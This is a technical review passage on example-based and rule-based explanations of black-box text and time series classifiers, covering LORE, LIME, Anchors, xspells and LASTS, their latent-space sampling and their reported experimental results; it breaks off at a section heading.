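# Exemplar and counterexemplar explanations for text and time series classifiers

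## What it means to explain a classifier by examples

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a sentence or an electrocardiogram, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Engineers build classifiers to flag hate speech, catch spam and detect heart disease. The most accurate ones tend to be deep neural networks or large ensembles of simpler models, and nobody can tell from their inner workings why a particular input got its label. Exemplar and counterexemplar explanations instead show a person similar inputs, some that the classifier gives the same label (exemplars) and others that it gives a different label (counterexemplars). By comparing the two groups, the person can form an idea of what the label depends on.

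### One decision of a black box

The classifier is usually written as a function b, for "black box", meaning a model whose workings are either unknown or unreadable. Given an input x with b(x) = y, the task is to explain, in a form people can understand, why b gave x the label y. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the problem this way for LORE, the first method of the family. It assumes nothing about how b works, but it does assume that whoever explains b may query it as often as necessary. That assumption suits a company stress-testing its own product much better than a person whose post has vanished from a social network. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) describes harder variants, in which only a fixed sample of past decisions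 is available, or only some of the features that the model uses are known.

An explanation can cover the whole model or a single decision. A global explanation replaces b with one readable model that imitates it on all inputs, but Pedreschi and colleagues judge that such imitations are often either too crude to be accurate or too complicated to read. A local explanation covers only how b behaves on inputs close to x. It relies on the hope that the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels, is simple near any one input even if it is very complicated overall. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that if the boundary were complicated around every training example, b would probably have overfitted, memorising its data and doing badly on new cases, contrary to the assumption that it is a good classifier. This argument makes local simplicity likely for a good classifier but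 doesn't guarantee it. Accurate image classifiers, for example, can change their label after alterations too small for people to see.

### Scores for words and time points

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, the most familiar local method. LIME scores the parts of an input by how much they contribute to the label, without using examples. For a text, it records each word as present (1) or absent (0), makes many copies with random words deleted, and queries the classifier on every copy. It then fits a linear model that approximates the classifier's output by adding up one weight for each word present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. A copy at distance D has weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets how quickly the weight falls off. A cap on the number of words with a non-zero weight keeps the result short enough to read.

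The linear model here is a surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box. Its fidelity is the share of inputs to which both models assign the same label. Ribeiro and colleagues stress that a surrogate can be faithful near x and wrong elsewhere, because a word that matters in one text may not matter in general.

Word scores can show that a classifier relies on an accident of its dataset, even when its accuracy is high. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

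The equivalent for a time series, a sequence of measurements taken at equal intervals, is a saliency map, which scores every time point. Both kinds of score are limited to what x already contains. A high score on the last part of a heartbeat shows a doctor where to look, but not what other shape would have led to a different label.

### Exemplars and counterexemplars

Examples fill that gap by putting whole alternative inputs next to x. For short texts, Lampridis, Guidotti and Ruggieri (2020), in *Explaining Sentiment Classification with Synthetic Exemplars and Counter-Exemplars*, define exemplars as texts that are close in meaning to x and get the same label from b. Counterexemplars are also close in meaning but get a different label. Suppose a classifier labels "the stupid brown fox" as hate. An exemplar might be "stupid red dog", and the counterexemplars might be "lovely brown cat" and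 "cute red cat". The same colours appear in the exemplar and the counterexemplars, so they seem not to matter. The word "stupid" most likely explains the difference in labels, but "cat" could also explain it, because it appears in both counterexemplars and not in the exemplar.

Readers can compare examples of heartbeats by eye. In an example from Spinnato, Guidotti and Monreale, a black box labels an electrocardiogram trace from the public ECG5000 dataset as normal. The exemplars are similar traces labeled normal, and the counterexemplars are similar traces labeled abnormal. The two groups differ mainly in a V-shape near the right-hand end, and the saliency map for the original trace also highlights its last observations.

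The classifier b assigns the labels of both exemplars and counterexemplars. If b classifies an ECG trace as normal, a counterexemplar is a trace that b classifies as abnormal, and a cardiologist might well disagree with that label. A program generates these traces for the explanation, so they are not recordings from patients.

*Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer* (Spinnato, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a counterexemplar as a plausible series that differs minimally from x and has a label other than b(x). Plausible here means coherent with the rest of the data. The terminology for exemplars is less settled. The same paper uses "prototype" as another word for exemplar, while an earlier paper on images, *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020), defines a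 prototype as one instance that represents a whole category and exemplars as a set of typical cases. In practice, the methods look for inputs that are similar to x and share its label.

### Why this label and not another

Counterexemplars are a kind of counterfactual explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000. This explanation shows how the decision depends on facts about the applicant without describing the inside of the model. It identifies the smallest change that would have led to a different outcome, and philosophers call the world with that change the "closest possible world". Wachter and colleagues want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or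 get a better result next time. They also argue that European data protection law contains no legally binding right to an explanation, and that organisations should offer counterfactuals anyway.

To find one by computer, they hold the model f fixed and search for an input x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures the distance between the original input and the new one. Raising λ step by step forces the output close enough to y′. A great deal then hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average, and asked what would move each prediction to the mean. One student had an exam score of 36 and a grade average of 3.9. With ordinary Euclidean distance, the search first moved the race variable, which can only be 0 or 1, to 2.02. With race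 restricted to its two real values, the answer was an exam score of 38.2 and a grade average of 1.2. After the researchers rescaled each variable by its standard deviation, it became 32.3 and 3.8. The model and the student had not changed, and yet the exam score now went down instead of up. "Closest" means little until somebody has chosen a distance.

The impossible race value is one case of a larger problem with unrealistic counterfactuals. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers solve nearly the same equation to find almost invisible changes that make a network mislabel a picture. Wachter and colleagues call this "a counterfactual by a different name", and suspect that the altered pictures lie slightly outside the space of real images. They conclude that x′ must come from a possible world as well as be close to x, and that nobody yet knew how to ensure this reliably for data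 such as images. The plausibility condition in the definition of a counterexemplar addresses the same concern.

The case for contrast also draws on psychology. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. A main finding is that people usually ask why P happened rather than Q, not just why P happened. Miller calls Q the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) illustrates the advantage with a picture of a bird. Someone who asks why a program labelled the picture a crow and not a magpie already accepts that it shows a bird, so a good answer can leave out beaks and feathers and point to the magpie's white colouring. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), brevity is not the only reason people prefer contrastive explanations, and they tend to ask for them when something seems abnormal.

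This evidence is about conversations between people, and it only partly supports counterexemplars. In Miller's account, the person asking has a particular foil in mind, but a counterexemplar only needs to have a different label. When the only labels are hate and neutral, the different label is always the foil. But Guidotti and colleagues also tested their image method on clothing pictures with ten labels. There, someone who asks why the classifier labeled a picture a shirt and not a bag might be shown a picture it labels a shoe.

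### Why texts and time series need their own neighbours

Every method described so far needs inputs that differ slightly from x. These are easy to make for tabular data. LORE's worked example is a loan applicant aged 22 with no job and no car who asks for 10,000. With "job" changed to "clerk", the row still describes a more or less plausible person.

LIME explains a classifier b's label for a text by deleting words at random and training a surrogate on b's labels for the resulting fragments. Deleting words from "the stupid brown fox" may leave "the brown", which b will label as it would any string, though hardly anybody would post it. Lampridis and colleagues object to LIME on this ground, because the surrogate learns to imitate b partly on fragments unlike real posts, and may reveal little about how b behaves on the posts people write.

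Spinnato and colleagues observe that a time series classifier's output barely changes when one observation changes, so probing a series point by point takes a lot of computation and reveals little. Altering the raw series enough to change the label carries a high risk of making it unrealistic. A common workaround is to cut the series into segments and alter them one at a time, but the result then depends on where the cuts fall and what replaces the altered segment, and both choices are arbitrary.

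These methods address this problem with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. The encoder ζ compresses an input x into a short vector z = ζ(x), and the decoder η rebuilds an approximation of x from z. The space of these vectors is called the latent space. The methods for texts and time series mostly use a variational autoencoder, whose training is meant to make points throughout the latent space decode into realistic data. A point near z should then decode into a new sentence or heartbeat that resembles x. A small change to z can therefore alter a whole sentence at once.

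A second benefit of the latent space is that a set of vectors forms a table, with one row of numbers per vector, so LORE's surrogate, a decision tree, can work there. A decision tree is a branching sequence of simple tests, such as whether the applicant is 25 or younger or whether the amount is above 5,000, that ends in a label. The path that x follows through the tree gives an if-then rule, called the factual rule, and a path to a different label gives a counterfactual rule. For the loan applicant, the factual rule is that if the applicant is 25 or younger, has no job and asks for more than 5,000, the loan is refused. In the latent space, however, a test concerns something like the fourth number of z, which means nothing to a reader. This is a good reason to show examples, which the tree's rules can help to select even when nobody can understand the rules.

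### The procedure and its versions

The first version of xspells, Lampridis and colleagues' method for short texts, illustrates the whole sequence. It encodes the text x as z, samples a large number of random vectors, and keeps those nearest to z. It then decodes each vector into a text and queries b for its label. These labelled artificial inputs are the neighbourhood of x. Next, it fits a decision tree to the vectors and their labels and takes the factual rule for z from the tree. The exemplars are the nearest neighbours that satisfy the rule's conditions and that b labels y, and the counterexemplars are the nearest ones that break the conditions and have another label.

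An overlapping group of researchers in Pisa developed most of this sequence of methods over several years. LORE (2018) worked on tabular data and did not need an autoencoder. ABELE, an image method that Guidotti and colleagues presented at a conference in 2019, moved the tree into a latent space. xspells appeared in 2020, as did the first version of LASTS, a time series method that Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2020) presented in *Explaining Any Time Series Classifier*. LASTS added a second tree with readable rules about shapelets, short stretches of a series whose presence helps to distinguish the classes. An extended version of xspells, with public code named *X SPELLS V2*, followed in 2022 and put more weight on the diversity of the examples.

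The 2023 version of LASTS, by Spinnato and colleagues, handles series with several simultaneous signals. Unlike the earlier version, it searches for the closest counterexemplar first and then builds the neighbourhood around it. *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling* (2023) applied the image method to dermatology. Later work on time series includes *MASCOTS* (Płudowski, Spinnato and colleagues, 2025), another counterfactual method that treats the classifier as a black box.

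Anyone given a few such examples may ask how the program selected these sentences or traces from all those it could have generated. They may also ask what the examples establish about why b labelled x as it did, given that b does assign them the labels shown.

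## Extracting rules from a surrogate decision tree

Most methods in this family choose their examples with a decision tree that approximates the black box near x. Fitting a readable tree to a black box is a technique about twenty years older than LORE. The approach is easiest to follow on tabular data, where every test in the tree concerns a named feature such as age or income.

### Reading the weights or querying the network

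Many early methods for turning a neural network into rules worked from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some required a particular architecture or training procedure. Others accepted ordinary networks but treated each hidden unit, a node between the input and the output, as either on or off. The resulting rules were typically too complex to understand.

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that extracts a decision tree from a trained network without using the network's weights. It needs only the network's label for any input, so it could also extract a tree from other opaque classifiers.

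An ordinary tree algorithm starts with all the training examples, picks the test that best separates the labels, splits the examples by that test and repeats the process on each part. Few examples remain deep in the tree, so the algorithm often chooses poor tests there. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating more inputs at each node that satisfy all the tests above it, and the network labels them. It draws each feature's value independently from that feature's distribution in the training data. In the experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before it chose a test.

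TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order. It always expands the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. The next test therefore goes where it can correct the most disagreements. Each test can be an "m-of-n" expression, which is true if at least m of its n conditions hold. A node stops growing once TREPAN is confident that nearly all inputs reaching it have the same label, and a cap on the number of tests keeps the tree readable.

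Craven and Shavlik tried this on four tasks. Fidelity on held-out test examples ranged from 85.7% for recognising promoters, a kind of DNA sequence, to 95.9% for a dataset of congressional votes. The extracted trees were also more accurate than trees grown directly from the training data. On heart disease data, the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, TREPAN's tree 81.8%, and a tree grown by the standard algorithm C4.5 71.0%.

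The promoter result shows that describing a whole network with one small tree loses some fidelity. The tree and the network disagreed on about one test sequence in seven, and a reader can't tell from the tree which ones.

### Two searches for neighbours

LORE fits a new tree for each x, and that tree only has to imitate b nearby. To locate the border between two labels, it needs neighbours on both sides, and random changes to x may produce very few with the other label. Guidotti and colleagues therefore search for the two groups separately. They use a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations by keeping the best ones, mixing them and changing them at random. The first search looks for neighbours with the same label as x, and scores a candidate v by

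fitness₌(v) = I(b(v) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, v)) − I(v = x)

The second looks for neighbours with a different label, and uses

fitness≠(v) = I(b(v) ≠ b(x)) + (1 − d(x, v)) − I(v = x)

I(·) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and d is a distance between 0 and 1. The last term stops the search from settling on x itself. Suppose one candidate is at distance 0.3 and has the same label as x, and another is at distance 0.1 and has a different label. They score 1.7 and 0.9 in the first search, and 0.7 and 1.9 in the second. Any candidate with the wanted label scores higher than any candidate without it, and among those with the wanted label, the closest scores highest.

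Each search starts from a population made up entirely of copies of x and runs for ten generations. In each generation, the program:

1. selects the candidates with the highest fitness;
2. applies crossover to about half of them, which means that two candidates swap their values for two randomly chosen features;
3. mutates about a fifth of them, replacing some values with random draws from the distribution of the feature concerned;
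4. queries b for the new labels and scores the candidates again.

Crossover has no effect until mutation has changed some of the copies. Mutation treats features as independent, as TREPAN does, so it can produce unlikely combinations, such as an 18-year-old with a doctorate. The preference for candidates close to x limits these combinations but doesn't rule them out.

LORE then merges the two populations into one neighbourhood of about 1,000 inputs, in principle half with each label. The second search moves its candidates towards the border from the far side, so the neighbourhood is densest around the border, where the tree's accuracy matters most.

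The distance has to handle both numbers and categories. If h of the m features are categorical, it is

d(x, v) = (h/m) · SimpleMatch(x, v) + ((m − h)/m) · NormEuclid(x, v)

SimpleMatch compares categorical features by whether their values are the same, and NormEuclid is a rescaled Euclidean distance for numerical features. If a bank describes applicants by age, job and income, one of the three features is categorical, so changing only the job moves an applicant a third of the greatest possible distance.

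Wachter and colleagues found that their counterfactuals differed considerably with the choice of distance. In LORE the choice seemed to matter much less. On a dataset of German borrowers, the tree gave x the same label as b for 96.6% of inputs with the normalised Euclidean distance and for 93.8% with cosine distance. Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the tree reduces the difference because it turns individual neighbours into general patterns. They compared how well the trees imitated b and how long the rules were, but did not check whether the rules stayed the same.

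### From the tree to factual and counterfactual rules

Once b has labelled the neighbours, a version of C4.5 fits a decision tree to them. In the paper's worked example, b refuses a loan to an applicant x who is 22, works as a clerk and has an income of 800. The path that x follows through the tree gives the factual rule:

if age ≤ 25, job = clerk and income ≤ 900, then deny.

Four other paths in the tree end in "grant". For each such path q, LORE computes nf(q, x), the number of conditions in q that x violates.

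| Path | Conditions | Conditions that x violates | nf |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 | income | 1 |
| q₂ | 17 < age ≤ 25, job = other | job | 1 |
| q₃ | age > 25, income ≤ 1,500, job = other | age, job | 2 |
| q₄ | age > 25, income > 1,500 | age, income | 2 |

LORE keeps every path that ties for the lowest count, here q₁ and q₂. According to the tree, the applicant would get the loan with an income above 900, or with another kind of job and the same income. The paper prints both rules with the outcome "deny", which must be a mistake for "grant", since LORE considers only paths that lead to the opposite decision.

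Counting conditions is a crude way to find the smallest change. An income condition that x misses by 100 counts the same as one that x misses by 100,000. The count also doesn't reflect whether a person could make the change. Guidotti and colleagues point out that for somebody aged 26, the condition "age ≤ 25" looks closer than "age > 30", although nobody can get younger.

A counterfactual rule describes a region of possible applicants. To build a single applicant, which the paper calls a counterfactual instance, LORE starts from x and changes only the features that violate the rule's conditions, moving each to the nearest value that satisfies them. For q₁, this gives a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 900 + ε, where ε is very small. For q₂, it gives a 22-year-old with another job and an income of 800. The tree would grant both loans, but the 2018 procedure does not query b to check whether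 b would grant them too.

### The 2018 experiments

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on three tabular datasets about people. The *adult* data contain 48,842 records with incomes above or below $50,000, the *compas* data cover more than 10,000 criminal defendants at high or lower risk, and the *german* data describe 1,000 borrowers with good or bad credit. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a random forest of 100 trees and a neural network on 80% of each dataset, then explained the labels these black boxes gave to the remaining 20%.

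Their measures compare the tree with b on different inputs. "Hit" is 1 if the tree and b give x the same label, and "c-hit" compares their labels for the counterfactual instance. Fidelity compares their labels across the neighbourhood. The researchers computed it as an F1 score, which balances precision and recall, instead of the share of matching labels.

One experiment compared LORE's local trees with a single global tree per black box, fitted to all the test inputs. On the *german* data, LORE's average fidelity was .988 and the global tree's was .571. On *compas*, the figures were .992 and .935, and LORE's trees had an average depth of about 5, compared with 12 for the global tree.

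The *german* gap is less dramatic than it looks because each score measures how well a tree fits its own training inputs. LORE trains its tree on artificial neighbours clustered around one borrower, while the global tree trains on 200 different borrowers. On hit, which is measured on the same inputs for both methods, LORE still led by .925 to .880, even though the global tree had trained on those borrowers.

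The comparison with LIME was closer than the paper's wording suggests. LORE had the higher hit score in six of the nine combinations of dataset and black box. LIME led in the other three, most clearly for the neural network on *adult*, where it scored .998 against LORE's .918.

LORE's weakest result was on counterfactual instances. Averaged over all datasets and black boxes, its hit was .962 and its fidelity .993, but its c-hit was only .588. In about four cases out of ten, the change that should have reversed the decision according to the tree did not change b's label. Other ways of generating neighbours did worse. A tree fitted to the 100 nearest real inputs had a c-hit of .349, and the three methods that added or resampled random inputs all scored near .5.

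Much of the shortfall probably arises because LORE places each of these instances just beyond a threshold in the tree, where a small error in the threshold is enough to invalidate it. If b grants loans to young clerks with incomes of at least 950, a tree with its threshold at 900 will agree with b on nearly every neighbour, but b will still refuse an applicant with an income of 900 + ε. High fidelity across a neighbourhood is therefore weak evidence that any particular counterfactual instance works, whereas one query to b shows whether it does.

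### Anchor searches for a rule without a tree

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) searches for a rule directly and tests each candidate on the black box itself. An anchor is a set of conditions, all true of x, that nearly guarantees b's label however the rest of the input changes. For a classifier that labels "This movie is not bad" as positive, the presence of "not" and "bad" is an anchor.

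The definition depends on a perturbation distribution D, a recipe for producing altered versions of x. For a text, the recipe replaces words outside the anchor with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For a table, it keeps the anchor's features and takes the rest of the row from other data. The precision of a rule A is the probability that b keeps its label on an altered input that satisfies A:

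prec(A) = P(b(v) = b(x)), with v drawn from D(v | A)

A rule A is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set to 0.95. Its coverage is the probability that an input drawn from D satisfies its conditions. The method searches for the anchor with the highest coverage.

The search begins with an empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition at a time. Calculating every candidate's precision would take a huge number of queries, so the program treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. It keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. At each step it uses its queries on the candidate with the highest estimate and the rival with the highest upper bound, until the two are far enough apart. A beam search carries the ten best candidates forward, so one bad early choice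 does not ruin the result. The program also drops any rule with lower coverage than the best anchor found so far, because adding conditions cannot increase coverage.

Since the program estimates precision from a sample, the guarantee itself holds only with a certain probability:

P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

When δ is 0.05, τ and 1 − δ are both 95%, but they mean different things. The threshold τ is the share of altered inputs on which b must keep its label, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the rule meets that threshold. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines the condition with a single tolerance δ for the share of changed labels, which leaves out the uncertainty from sampling.

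The threshold applies to inputs drawn from D, and real inputs may follow a different distribution. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on real test rows from three tabular datasets, with three classifiers for each. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% and was below 95% in two of the nine combinations. Average coverage ranged from 1.1% to 28.6%, so some anchors applied to very few other rows.

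Anchors get longer as x gets closer to the decision boundary. One man in the *adult* data had a predicted probability of 0.57 of earning more than $50,000, and his anchor had nine conditions, including country, race, occupation and an age between 28 and 37, so it essentially described only him. A rule that fixes every feature of x always qualifies as an anchor, which ensures that the search ends, but such a rule is useless as an explanation.

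Anchor's clear advantage over LORE is that it estimates precision directly from b's labels, without a surrogate. However, it needs numerical features to be cut into ranges beforehand, and it offers no counterfactual rules. An anchor gives conditions that are enough to keep the label, but doesn't show which change would reverse it.

### Why repeated runs give different rules

Two runs of LORE on the same x can produce different rules. Crossover and mutation are random, so each run generates different neighbours. The tree algorithm can then magnify small differences between the neighbourhoods, because it chooses one test at a time and doesn't revise earlier choices. If income and job separate the labels almost equally well, a difference of a few neighbours may change which one the tree tests first, and that choice affects every test below it.

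To measure the effect, Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchor ten times on each input and compared the features in the resulting rules. They used the Jaccard coefficient, the number of features that two rules share divided by the number that appear in either. For support vector machines, LORE scored .82 and Anchor .32 on the *german* data, and .71 and .70 on *compas*. The coefficient ignores thresholds, so rules that differ only in using "income ≤ 900" or "income ≤ 1,400" count as identical, although the difference matters to an applicant who wants to know how much more to earn.

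This kind of instability differs from giving different explanations to two similar people, and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measures the two separately. It defines stability as the agreement between explanations of the same x from several random sets of neighbours, and regularity as the agreement between explanations of similar inputs. Two similar inputs may correctly receive different explanations if b's decision boundary runs between them. But when two runs disagree about the same x, the explanation method must be the cause, because b has not changed.

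The Pisa researchers responded in 2022 with LOREsa, where "sa" stands for "stable and actionable". It generates five neighbourhoods instead of one, fits a tree to each and merges the five trees into a single tree, from which it reads the rules as before. This is meant to average out random variation between neighbourhoods. If b provides probabilities as well as labels, the genetic search uses them to score a candidate higher as it approaches the decision boundary, even before it crosses.

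Two other changes address problems with the original counterfactuals. Users can list features that must stay fixed, such as age or sex, and LOREsa discards any counterfactual rule that would alter them. It also queries b with each counterfactual instance and withholds those that don't change the label. This check removes the failures behind the c-hit of .588, but it can leave an applicant with fewer suggestions or none.

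In tests on many datasets and black boxes, the largest difference between explanations of the same input over five runs fell from an average of .259 with LORE to .107 with LOREsa. The rules also became shorter and more general, with their average coverage of the neighbourhood rising from 49% to 74%, but their precision dropped from 99% to 77%. The lower precision is hard to reconcile with the merged tree's reported fidelity of 99%, since the factual rule is one of the tree's paths.

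Results on the *german* data also cast doubt on whether the neighbourhoods were balanced. LOREsa's factual rules there had on average just under one condition, covered 87% of the neighbours and had a precision of 100%, so at least 87% of the neighbours must have had the same label as x. The second genetic search must often have failed to find inputs with another label, and without them a tree contains no counterfactual rules.

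*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) argues that LORE generates neighbours whose distribution differs from that of the original data, and that its greedy tree algorithm tends to produce needlessly complicated rules. Merging several trees does not address the first criticism, because all five are built from the same kind of artificial neighbours.

Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Go Linear*, attribute the instability of local surrogates mainly to how they sample neighbourhoods. Their method, ILLUME, doesn't generate neighbours. It trains a neural network once on a whole dataset together with b's outputs. For each x, this network produces a matrix W(x), which turns the features into a short vector z = W(x)x. A single decision tree, fitted to the vectors of the whole dataset, then imitates b for all inputs. Training also penalises the network for giving very different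 matrices to similar inputs.

ILLUME's tree takes as input vectors that readers can't interpret, but its tests are easy to translate back into the original features. For a given x, each number in its vector z is a weighted sum of those features, so a test on z becomes a test on that sum. ILLUME then simplifies this into a separate range for each feature, which loses some accuracy because it calculates each range as if the other features stayed fixed. For example, if the tree requires two features to add up to at most 1, and both are 0 for x, each feature could rise to 1 by itself. The readable rule therefore allows both to be 1, even though their sum would be 2 and break the tree's condition.

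When the tree disagrees with b about x, ILLUME uses the explanation of the nearest input that b gives the same label as x and that the tree classifies correctly. Piaggesi and colleagues call this "perfect fidelity", but the explanation then describes a different input. They found ILLUME's explanations more robust than those of existing methods on synthetic data and 18 real datasets. However, ILLUME needs a dataset in advance, whereas LORE needs only x, access to b and some knowledge of how the features vary.

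*ReasonX* (2026) keeps the surrogate tree but lets users query it. In one of its examples, a tree of depth three learns the labels that a neural network predicts for its own training data, much as in TREPAN but without extra artificial inputs. The tree can also be fitted locally to a generated neighbourhood of x, in which case the explanations are valid only for x. The program uses b to compute the fidelity of each contrastive rule, so users can see which rules agree with b's predictions.

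None of these systems generates realistic neighbours for sentences or heartbeats. LOREsa represents a text only by which words are present or absent, so its neighbours are the same kind of fragments that LIME produces. ILLUME requires features that are already meaningful to a reader, and a single time point in an electrocardiogram is not.

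## Generating similar texts and series in a latent space

xspells and LASTS generate neighbours for sentences and heartbeats by changing the latent vector z and decoding the result. Whether these neighbours look realistic, and whether they resemble x at all, depends on how the autoencoder is trained and how the program picks vectors around z.

### What a variational autoencoder minimises

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to rebuild its training data. It can map the data to vectors anywhere in the latent space, and the decoder isn't trained on vectors from the gaps between them, so these may decode into nonsense.

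A variational autoencoder fills the gaps by making two changes. First, the encoder ζ gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent feature instead of a single number, and z is a random draw from the normal distributions they describe. Second, the loss, which is the quantity that training minimises, includes a penalty:

loss(x) = error(x, η(z)) + β · KL

KL = ½ Σ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

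The error term measures how much the reconstruction η(z) differs from x. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distributions are from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sum runs over all latent features, and β sets the weight of the KL penalty. A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds nothing to KL, while one with μ = 3 and σ = 0.1 adds about 6.3.

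The two terms conflict. Rebuilding x is easiest if each training example has its own small region of the latent space, far from the others, but the penalty pulls all the regions towards the same broad area around zero, so they overlap. The decoder therefore also has to produce sensible outputs for points between two training examples. After training, decoding a random vector drawn from the standard normal distribution has a good chance of producing a realistic input.

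An adversarial autoencoder serves the same purpose, using an extra network trained to distinguish the encoder's vectors from random draws. Spinnato and colleagues use a variational autoencoder by default because it has only one loss to minimise and is usually easier to train.

Because z is a random draw, encoding the same x twice gives two slightly different vectors, which could lead to different explanations. To reduce this variation, LASTS encodes x 1,000 times and keeps the vector whose reconstruction is closest to x.

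### Networks for texts and for series

In *Explaining short text classification with diverse synthetic exemplars and counter-exemplars*, Lampridis, State and colleagues (2022) tested the extended version of xspells on hate speech tweets, film reviews, YouTube comments, political statements and questions. They built their own autoencoder from LSTM layers, which process a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. The encoder and the decoder have one layer each. They tried sizes from 100 to 2,500 features for z and chose 500 as a compromise between accurate reconstruction and training time.

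The study also used Optimus, a variational autoencoder that its developers had trained on Wikipedia. The model's latent vectors have 768 features, and Lampridis and colleagues trained it further on each dataset for ten epochs (passes through the data) with β = 0.5. A lower β favours accurate reconstruction over smooth generation of new sentences. The public code, *X SPELLS V2*, directly covers only the LSTM autoencoders, so repeating the Optimus runs requires downloading that model and adapting its scripts.

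Time series need far fewer latent features. LASTS uses a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the series. The encoder and decoder each have eight layers. Spinnato and colleagues started with two latent features for each dataset and added more until at least 90% of the reconstructed series kept their label. They ended up with between 2 and 32 features across 15 datasets. Their running example is a synthetic series of 128 observations, which the encoder compresses to 1.344 and −2.005.

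### Sampling around a text

xspells draws 600 random vectors from the whole latent space and keeps the 200 nearest to z by Euclidean distance. Lampridis and colleagues intend this to balance variety among the neighbours against similarity to x.

With so many latent features, however, the nearest third of a random sample is hardly nearer than the rest. Suppose that z and the 600 vectors come from a standard normal distribution with 500 features. The typical distance between z and a random vector is then √1,000, or about 31.6. The 200 nearest vectors lie within about 31.2, and even the single nearest is usually about 29 away. The surrogate tree is therefore trained on a nearly random selection of texts.

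Some of the published examples are consistent with this. For the question "What is money made of", one exemplar from Optimus was "what s the third largest city in america". Both are questions, but they have little else in common.

The random vectors may also decode mostly into texts with the same label, which would leave the tree little to learn from. If fewer than 40% of the neighbours belong to the smaller class, xspells adds artificial ones with a procedure called SMOTE. It takes a vector a from the smaller class and one of its nearest neighbours c from the same class, and places a new vector at a random point on the line between them:

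new vector = a + r(c − a), with r between 0 and 1

If 50 of the 200 neighbours have a different label from x, for example, 100 such vectors would even out the classes.

SMOTE by itself gives each new vector the label of the two vectors it was made from, without querying b. The decoder might turn a vector halfway between two texts that b labels neutral into a text that b labels hate. Lampridis and colleagues do not make clear whether b labels the added vectors too. They switched SMOTE off for Optimus, so this concern applies only to their own autoencoder.

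### Four ways to sample around a series

The first version of LASTS ran LORE's genetic search in the latent space, mutating and recombining latent vectors instead of rows in a table. The 2023 version instead samples directly around a chosen vector, and Spinnato and colleagues compared four ways of sampling.

Gaussian sampling adds random noise to z:

z′ = z + θu

Here u is a vector of independent standard normal draws, and θ sets how far the samples spread. Uniform-sphere sampling instead draws vectors evenly from a ball of radius θ around z.

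Adding noise tends to move vectors further from the origin than the decoder's training vectors. In a latent space with 32 features, vectors drawn from a standard normal distribution have a typical length of √32, or about 5.7. With θ = 2, the noise adds a variance of 4 to each feature's original variance of 1, so the typical length becomes √(32 × 5), or about 12.6. The decoder was trained on almost no vectors that long, so its output for them may not resemble anything in the data.

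Gaussian-matched sampling corrects the spread by dividing the result:

z′ = (z + θu) / √(1 + θ²)

When θ is 2, dividing by √5, or about 2.24, brings the variance back to 1 and the typical length to 5.7. When θ is 0.1, the divisor is only 1.005, so the correction matters mainly when θ is large.

The division also shifts the centre of the samples towards the origin. For the series encoded as z = (1.344, −2.005), samples with θ = 2 centre on about (0.60, −0.90). The method guarantees a standard normal distribution when z is a random draw, but an explanation concerns one particular z, whose neighbourhood should surround it.

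The fourth option, matched uniform, therefore uses Gaussian-matched sampling to search for a counterexemplar and uniform-sphere sampling to build the neighbourhood around it. Spinnato and colleagues checked whether z fitted into the resulting neighbourhood with a score where 1 means it belongs and −1 means it is an outlier. Matched uniform scored 1 on all four datasets in this comparison, while Gaussian-matched sampling scored between −0.55 and 0.64. They chose matched uniform as the default.

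The main gain over the genetic search was speed. Generating a neighbourhood took 5 to 8 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 56 to 81 seconds for the genetic search. The new samplers did not make the surrogate tree more faithful on their own. When shapelet-based trees explained a neural network on the GunPoint dataset of hand movements, fidelity was 98% with the genetic search and 78% to 84% with the four new samplers. The new version matched the old one only after the researchers also changed how it extracts subsequences for the tree.

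### How LASTS finds the closest counterexemplar

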